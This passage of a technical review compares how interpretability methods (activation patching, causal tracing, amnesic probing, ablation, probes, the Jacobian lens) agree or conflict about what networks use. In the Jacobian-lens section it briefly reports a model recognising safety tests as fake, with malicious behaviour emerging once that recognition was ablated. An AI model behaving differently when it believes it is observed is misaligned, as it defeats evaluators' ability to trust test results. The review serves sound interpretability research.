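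The choice of metric matters because probability is not proportional to logits. If there are two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the correct answer's probability by 46 percentage points, whereas raising it from −7 to −5 adds only 0.6 points. A component's apparent importance, measured by probability, therefore depends on the rest of the model. Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer, because that answer's probability may already be close to zero in the corrupted run and cannot fall much further.

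Zhang and Nanda generally prefer logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but it has a flaw. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model may reduce that preference. In the earlier example, a patch that left the model undecided between "Rome" and "Paris" would move the logit difference from −3 to 0 and score 0.5, even if it restored no information about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit separately.

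*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, notes that the choice of corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. Its experiments use two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

Even with careful corruption, the layer that causal tracing identifies can depend on how the prompt is phrased. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used causal tracing to locate the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and got layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the phrasing. For a fact about Seattle's Space Needle, the layer changed from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but they are a reason to test several phrasings before assigning a fact to one layer.

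### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can produce the expected output without revealing how the network normally works. For the patch to succeed, activations along the direction must differ between the two inputs, and changing them must be able to affect the output. A direction can have these two properties for unrelated reasons.

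They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Unit h₁ varies with x but has no connection to the output, and h₂ has a connection but is zero for every input. Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂. Because h₁ differs between the two inputs, the patch also changes h₂, and the hidden activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output that patching h₃ would have given.

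Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that seemed to carry the position of the names. One direction was in the MLP of layer 8, to which Wang and colleagues had attributed only a small role, and another was in the residual stream after that layer. They removed the part of the MLP direction that later computation could not read, and the part of the residual stream direction that the name movers could not read. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. Above 100%, the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

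| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passed every check. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They conclude that patching the MLP direction created an information route that the model does not ordinarily use.

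In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part, because natural inputs can vary in ways that later layers cannot read. In the toy network, even h₃ fails the test. When they remove its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

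That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. The formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, because what remains of both directions is the same. With or without rescaling, removing the disconnected part does not identify h₃ as the genuine direction, so the objection to this test still holds.

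Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the answer, so a component is important if patching it shifts the logit difference by almost half, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer. In their experiments on factual recall, patches along a single direction did change the model's answers, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

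The two sides partly disagree about what a patch should reveal. Wu and colleagues regard any such direction as a discovery about the network's causal structure. The test with the whole MLP activation is nonetheless evidence against the network using that direction on natural inputs. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two effects within the MLP might normally cancel each other, but they think it unlikely that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair.

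By 2025, Grant and colleagues had placed the dispute within the wider problem of interventions that create unnatural activations, some harmless and some not. In 2026, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models and found that distributed alignment search readily exploits them. When the search was trained on models whose pathways took individual units outside their normal range, those pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100% of its successes at choosing between "he" and "she". In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers cut the share of such successes from nearly all to under 5%.

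These results confirm that a search can succeed through the wrong route when one is available, but they do not show how often unmodified models contain such routes. Liu and Chen found few signs of them, though their test can miss many.

### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a model's knowledge. Their editing method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The method's success seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

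Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect at several layers and then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

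score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

The size of the causal tracing effect barely predicted how well edits worked, which is evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

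ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so this comparison left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

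Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing identifies which activations carry the fact during a run, while editing identifies where a change of weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others. Makelov and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that an edit such as ROME's can work by activating a dormant pathway. They approximated ROME's edits with interventions along single directions, and when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the scores fell below 0.001. An edit could therefore succeed in an MLP layer that has no role in recalling the fact.

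More recent evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Causal tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts. It predicted which layers were best to edit in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but did so much less well in Dream (0.33), where edits worked across a wider range of layers.

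The LLaDA result compares the average pattern across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether tracing predicts which individual facts are easy to edit at a given layer, so the two results don't contradict each other. Tracing may therefore help to choose a general region to edit in some models, but a successful edit is not good evidence that the model stored the fact at that location.

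## Studies that decode and intervene in the same network

After using a probe to decode a property from a network's activations, a researcher can change the activations the probe relied on and see whether the network's output changes. Such experiments compare the information that can be decoded from a layer with the information the network uses. The two match closely in some networks but not in others.

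### Erasing, flipping and steering

Suppose a linear probe separates singular from plural subjects along a direction v of length 1, with the boundary at zero. The position of an activation h along that direction is h · v. Researchers change it in three main ways:

| Intervention | New activation | Position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | h − (h · v)v | Becomes zero |
| Flip | h − 2(h · v)v | Changes sign |
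| Steer | h + βv | Moves by β on every input |

Erasing a property from a network's activations tests whether the output depends on that property. Flipping the property allows a more specific prediction. If a model uses grammatical number to choose a verb, flipping the number from singular to plural should make it switch to a plural verb, not just make more mistakes. Steering activations along a direction can show that the direction influences the output, but a large push may change the output only because it takes activations outside their normal range.

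Steering can also fail with a direction that the network uses. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removing one direction from Chameleon-7B damaged its spatial reasoning, but adding an equal amount of it to every token did not reliably restore that reasoning. The researchers infer that the useful information is in how the amount varies between tokens.

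The original two-unit toy system shows that the choice of which direction to erase also matters. Both units carry the stimulus, only A determines the output, and the best decoder weights B four times as heavily as A. Erasing the decoder's direction leaves the combination 4A − B, from which a new probe can still recover the stimulus 77.2% of the time. The system's output is correct equally often. If the researcher instead erases the direction of the difference between the average activations for the two stimuli, (1, 1)/√2, only A − B remains. The stimulus cancels out, so no probe can recover it and the output is correct half the time.

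Erasing a probe's direction, then training a second probe and erasing its direction too, would also remove the information about the stimulus, but only by deleting both dimensions of the system's activity. The first large study of this kind had the same drawback.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which decodable properties BERT uses to predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP): they trained a linear probe for a property on the last layer, erased the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat always guessing the most common label. The model then predicted words from the altered activations. For comparison, the researchers erased the same number of random directions.

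BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. It was this high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
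| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet erasing the boundaries did not reduce the network's performance. Dependency labels were the hardest property to decode, and erasing them reduced performance the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in performance after removal was close to zero (p = 0.87).

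With only six properties, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot show that no relation exists. Ranking the properties by the damage their removal did also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions erased, from dependency labels down to phrase ends. Removing dependency labels erased most of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and erasing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore decline to rank the properties by importance.

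They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. Accuracy returned to 93–97% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%. Erasing those labels had evidently removed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the tests with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). Mean projection erases one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE also uses the labels and guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property. For dependency labels, each method needed 41 projections, while INLP needed 779.

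| Word accuracy after erasing | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| With INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| With mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| With LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |

In two of the three cases, random removal now did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results were not evidence that BERT used the property. The precise methods do provide such evidence, because accuracy stayed at about 94% when the same small number of random directions was erased. But with these methods, erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by between 7 and 15 percentage points instead of about 85, and fine-grained part of speech became the property whose erasure lowered accuracy most.

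Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the tests of phrase boundaries, the clearest examples of decodable information that BERT seemed not to use. INLP's imprecision probably does not explain those results, because erasing too much would have lowered accuracy more. The task may explain them better, since BERT could predict a visible word with little grammatical information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Erasing phrase boundaries also lowered accuracy more in middle layers than in most others. The finding that BERT did not use phrase boundaries therefore applies to one layer and one task.

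Later layers can also recompute information that a researcher erases. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers while the word was visible in the input, and probes on the layers after it lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. An early erasure that has little effect on the output may therefore have removed information that the network used but could quickly recompute.

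### Complete and selective interventions

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that such experiments mean little unless the intervention is *complete*, changing the target property fully, and *selective*, leaving other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" was a measure of probes, not of interventions.) To check, they train separate validation probes and compare the probabilities these give before and after the intervention. For a flip,

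completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

selectivity = 1 − δ(P′_after, P′_before) / m,

where P refers to the target property, P′ to another property, δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest value that δ could take. If the goal is "plural" and the validation probe gives it a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. The goal of an erasure is equal probabilities, and the formula doubles δ when there are two labels. A validation probe that still gives one label 0.9 then yields 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

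They tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). These are the last-layer results for four of the methods, each at its best setting:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
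|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also gives a strong example of decoding and intervention agreeing. The validation probe decoded the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy, and BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. At most settings, flipping the encoded number made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, whereas general damage would have left it guessing.

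The large gap in completeness is surprising because AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP. Canby and colleagues suggest that flipping "boy" to plural corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys", whereas no English sentence has a subject without number. Validation probes were not trained on activations like those that erasure produces, and a probe can make a confident prediction from an activation that contains no relevant information. The low scores may partly reflect this problem with the measurement.

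No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear flips did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and reports perfect completeness for a new method. But completeness is measured with a validation probe, so a high score shows that the decodable information has changed, which may not be the information the network uses. In the toy system, reversing B alone would make the best decoder wrong about the stimulus 91% of the time without changing the output.

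### Removing selective units

Researchers can also test individual units. A *class-selective* unit in an image classifier is much more active for one class of image than for the others, and probes tend to rank such units as important.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues ablated units in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal tended to harm performance (a rank correlation of −0.43). Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, perhaps because a unit that detects edges helps identify many classes without being selective for any. In later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

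Hayne and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, ablated groups of units in four well-known image networks and found only a weak relation between the units that probes picked out and those whose removal impaired performance. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity was a better predictor of impairment. This is plausible because a unit's contribution to the next layer is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight, so a highly selective but weakly active unit may contribute little.

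The measured effect of ablating a unit depends largely on whether researchers look at overall accuracy or accuracy by class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared removing single units with removing random directions in the same layer. Removing single units reduced accuracy more for particular classes, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes how ablating a selective unit lowered accuracy for some classes and raised it for others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit responded to, so even a real, specific effect may not match the unit's label.

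Hu and colleagues cite Bau and colleagues (2020) as evidence that some units with a recognisable meaning do affect a model's behaviour. In a network that generates pictures of scenes, for example, Bau and colleagues added or removed objects by switching small sets of units on or off. The change in the picture matched the units' apparent meaning, which is more specific evidence than a fall in accuracy.

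These results are compatible, because the average selective unit can matter little for overall accuracy even if some units have a strong and specific effect.

### A network that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports mismatches in both directions between decodability and causal effect in a network that counts objects. The network is a 12-layer vision transformer, trained on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. The researchers patched activations, one layer at a time, between pairs of images that differed by one or more objects, and trained linear probes to decode the count.

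| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count decodable from an object's patch | Barely | Weakly | Over 90% |
| Patching an object's patch changes the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Count decodable from the summary position | Barely | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Patching the summary position changes the answer | No | No | Yes |

In early layers, copying in an extra object adds one to the count, as expected. In middle layers, the researchers took an object present in both images and copied its activation from the two-object image into the one-object image. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the patch showed the same object in both images. The copied activation must therefore have contained information about the rest of the two-object image.

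That information was incomplete. Copying a rectangle's activation from an image of three objects into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The network may spread the count over many patches, in which case a probe given only one patch would do badly.

By the middle layers, a probe could read the count at the summary position, yet replacing the activation there did not change the answer. The researchers suggest that attention was still adding information from the object patches, which came from the original image and could restore the original count. If so, the network might use the count at the summary position in a normal run, even though changing it there is not enough to control the answer. Patching the summary position and the object patches together would help show whether it does.

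The researchers found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one trained network.

### A probe for truth

Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe direction that does affect the output, and asked which parts of the direction are responsible. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true. A direction in layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and erasing it changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

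They then used a sparse autoencoder to describe the layer in terms of 16,384 features and ranked these features in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's. The second was by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would alter the difference between the logits of "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both lists.

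Ablating the shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still gave valid answers every time.

Part of this gap is built in, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output. A further comparison, with 16 features in each set, suggests that this is not the whole explanation:

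| How they chose the features | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including how active the feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Intervening on the features with the largest gradients flipped few answers, so choosing by gradient does not guarantee a large effect. The most effective set was chosen using the probe's direction and how strongly each feature was active, without the gradient. Average activity similarly improved the predictions of Hayne and colleagues. The probe therefore contained useful causal information, but using its weights alone was a poor way to extract it.

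The role of the effective features is less clear. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. But removing features that add a constant amount to the score for "True" would have the same effect, whether or not the model uses them to distinguish true statements from false ones. Replacing the features with their average values would test this, as in the earlier example of a unit whose constant activity mattered.

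### Cases of agreement

The best-known example of a probe and an intervention agreeing is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model was given only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on a chosen square, the model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach.

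Changing a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, and the researchers could predict which. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce the right set. The experiment therefore supports the causal claim that the model uses its record of the board to work out legal moves, just as an output of 12 supported the partial-sum hypothesis in the interchange example.

The first probes of the board had to be nonlinear. Nanda and others later found that linear probes worked well if they classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. They also found that simple changes to the model's activations along the probes' directions altered its moves. A probe with poorly chosen labels can therefore understate how directly a network represents something.

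Marks and Tegmark, whose work Tiwari and colleagues build on, added and subtracted truth directions inside language models. This caused the models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. A general bias towards one answer cannot explain the result, because the answers changed both ways.

Decoding and intervention agree about a direction in Chameleon-7B that separates text from images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* erased this direction while the model solved text-only problems. Accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task but rose by 5.6 on logical expressions, and none of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. A probe on this direction was most accurate at the layer where erasing it did the most harm, even though the probe described earlier had perfect accuracy at every layer. Erasing the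 same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching design, lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points, so training on images seems to have made the direction important.

### Finding directions by their effects

Instead of training a probe and then testing it, researchers can define directions by their effect on the output from the start. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate

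J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

the average effect of a small change in the layer's activation h on the final layer, at the same and later positions, over a thousand passages of text. Multiplying J by h and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for each token. The highest scores go to the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point.

The lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, counted to five. These words appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues interpret such words as concepts that the model is using and could report if asked. They tested this interpretation with several interventions. In one, they suppressed the directions found by the lens, and the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences but did poorly at more complex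 reasoning.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Ablating the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not otherwise appeared. If that behaviour appears only when these particular representations are removed, the recognition was decodable and also affected what the model did.

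The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and ablating the representations that the training had added largely reversed the improvement.

As with the shared features in the truth study, some agreement between decoding and intervention is built in, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The method does not guarantee that these directions will matter for silent reasoning, or that the model will still write fluently without them, so the results on reasoning and fluency are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token.

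### What separates agreement from disagreement

Decoding and intervention seem most likely to agree when the task requires the decoded property and later stages of the network still need to use it. Othello-GPT cannot reliably predict legal moves without information about the board, and BERT cannot choose the right verb form without the subject's number. By contrast, phrase boundaries were of little use for reproducing a word already visible in the input. In the counting network's final layers, the object patches contained a count, but the summary position no longer took it from them.

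Agreement also depends on how the researcher turns a probe into an intervention. A probe can give large weights to features that are rarely active or to an unused signal, as the toy decoder did with B. Directions computed from differences between average activations avoid some of these problems. Marks and Tegmark found that these directions affected a model's answers more than directions from other probes that classified about as well.

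But erasing an average difference does not always have a selective effect. The study of Chameleon also examined BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, a probe along the average difference between text and images reached 0.73 accuracy, yet erasing that direction did not selectively impair spatial reasoning. In the generation pathway, erasing the corresponding direction reduced spatial accuracy by 16.8 percentage points more than it reduced accuracy on the control tasks.

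The researchers explain the difference partly by geometry. In the understanding pathway, the direction nearly coincided with the one along which activations varied most, so it probably mixed spatial information with much else. They propose checking how much of the activity lies along a direction, whether the direction that is easiest to read is also the one with causal effects, and whether a different contrast would reveal those effects better. These checks are more useful for describing mismatches than for predicting them. The first would have been misleading for Chameleon, where the effective direction accounted for only 0.14% of the activity at layer 5 after the researchers removed the average. The second requires already knowing the causal direction, and the third involves searching for the contrast with the strongest selective effect.

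Some apparent disagreements may instead arise because the network undoes the intervention. Later layers in BERT recovered erased parts of speech, and the counting network may have overwritten the patched summary position. Li and colleagues allowed for this in Othello-GPT by repeating their edit at successive layers, since later layers could otherwise recompute the original board from the list of moves. If they had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that the board was decodable but unused.

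## Tests on systems whose workings are known

When two methods disagree about a brain or a trained network, researchers usually have no independent way to tell which result is right. They can instead apply the methods to a system that engineers designed and check whether the results match the design. They can also use networks so small that it is possible to list the possible explanations and count how many pass a test.

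### A processor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's circuits and written a simulation that gives the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the first ten seconds of each.

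Engineers understand this chip at every level. A decoder turns each instruction from memory into signals that control the other parts. Registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds them using circuits called adders. Adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least some of this organisation.

Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

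| Effect of lesioning one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All games start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

None of the 186 transistors in the last row is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some are. These transistors help to carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game may depend on a particular transistor only because of the operations its program uses.

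The lesions correctly identified transistors that were causally relevant to starting a game, but it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's causal role from the game that failed. More precise lesions would not prevent this mistake, since lesions of single transistors are already more precise than almost any lesion in a brain.

Some lesions may also have stopped the games by disrupting other parts of the chip, because a transistor that is always on can send them abnormal signals, much as zero ablation can in a network. Jonas and Kording lesioned transistors only one at a time, so the 1,565 that seemed unnecessary could include some that back each other up.

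Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they had isolated a simpler behaviour, such as the processor performing the same mathematical operation at every step. If one program only added numbers and another only copied them, transistors that mattered for the first but not the second would be good candidates for parts of the adder. Neuroscientists use comparison tasks for the same reason, but Jonas and Kording point out that behaviours requiring only one aspect of the brain are extremely difficult to find.

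### Recording from the processor

Jonas and Kording imitated neural recordings by counting each time a transistor switched on as a spike. Their correlational analyses produced results that looked like those from real brains.

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The five examples they show are not directly related to pixel brightness |
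| Average activity of small regions | Different regions had different rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Registers influenced the accumulator, which stores results | Correct |
| Granger causality | Two parts of the decoder communicated during Donkey Kong | They work independently |
| Granger causality | The accumulator did not influence the registers during Pitfall | It does |
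| Six components summarising all transistors | Some followed the clock signal or the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real and important |

The tuning to brightness probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity changed between stages of the game. A model that assumed the transistors acted independently predicted the combined activity of 64 of them very poorly, even though pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated.

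Several of these results are correct, but someone who did not already know the design could not have told the correct Granger results from the incorrect ones. Even the correct results reveal little about how the processor works. For example, finding a component that follows the clock does not explain how the chip uses the clock to carry out instructions.

An algorithm used the chip's complete wiring diagram to sort transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of these groups reflected function, such as transistors that store a state, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how the chip computes.

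### Whether a processor is a fair test

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors and typically have far more inputs, and brains do much more in parallel. They also accept that studying the tuning of single units may make more sense in a brain, because its areas may be more strongly modular. But the chip is much smaller than a brain, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment, so it should be easier to understand in these respects.

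A processor is also a general-purpose machine. The games differ in their programs, which the chip reads from memory, so a search for transistors specialised for one game was bound to fail. Learning changes a brain's own connections, so a brain could contain parts specialised for a learned behaviour. Lesions might therefore be less misleading in a brain than they were in the processor.

Because of these differences, the study cannot show how often the same methods mislead neuroscientists. It does show that the methods can produce plausible but mistaken accounts of function even from complete, noiseless data, so collecting more data will not by itself prevent such mistakes.

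### Artificial networks as a test for neuroscience

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience's tools than a microprocessor because they have more in common with brains. Their units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, and training, rather than an engineer, sets the strengths of their connections. Some networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the visual cortex of primates.

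Lindsay proposes using a method to form a hypothesis about a trained network and then testing the hypothesis with an intervention. Unlike Jonas and Kording, she does not want to test methods only on systems whose workings researchers already know. Knowing the answer can guide researchers towards it, and they may then credit the method with a discovery they would not have made without that knowledge.

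Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. An analysis separates the activity of one layer into components related to the digit and components related to the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise components should make the network better at recognising digits.

Lindsay would grade the outcome on four levels:

1. The analysis gives no interpretable result.
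2. It offers some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
3. It suggests a clear experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the prediction.

She also recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and reporting every result, so that failures do not disappear from the record.

Some methods are hard to test this way. Most artificial networks respond identically each time they receive the same input, so a researcher would have to add noise to study how units' random fluctuations are related, and the result could depend on the kind of noise she chose. Choice probability has the same problem, because it relies on variation between trials with the same stimulus. Rhythms and local field potentials are also hard to reproduce realistically.

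Lindsay and David Bau continued this argument in 2023 in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, which proposes applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks as a much-needed test of the methods.

### Many explanations for one small network

Confirming a prediction is strong evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would predict something else. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for such rivals in very small networks. Their main example was a network that computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

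A hand-built network shows how several explanations can arise. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, and let the network have three hidden units:

p = a + b
r = a + b
q = 1 if both inputs are on, otherwise 0

score = p/2 + r/2 − 2q.

The network answers "on" if the score is above 0.25.

| Inputs that are on | p | r | q | Score | Score without r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
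| One | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The network still answers correctly if a researcher removes either r or p alone. Three circuits therefore reproduce its behaviour perfectly: p with q, r with q, and all three units.

Even the full circuit has more than one interpretation. Unit p computes a OR b if any value above 0 counts as "on", but a AND b if only 2 counts. The same is true of r. The network's answers are consistent with both units computing OR, or with one computing OR and the other AND.

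A researcher can settle whether r computes AND with an interchange intervention, copying r's value from a run with one input on into a run with neither on. If r computed AND, it would be off in both runs and the swap should change nothing. But the score rises from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changes to "on", so r does not compute AND. The same test shows that p does not compute AND either.

Méloux and colleagues found far more ambiguity in a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They identified 85 circuits that each gave every correct answer on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Like the first labels for p and r, these roughly 45,500 explanations only had to fit the neurons' activations. They also used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and between them they could be matched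 to the network's neurons in 159 ways.

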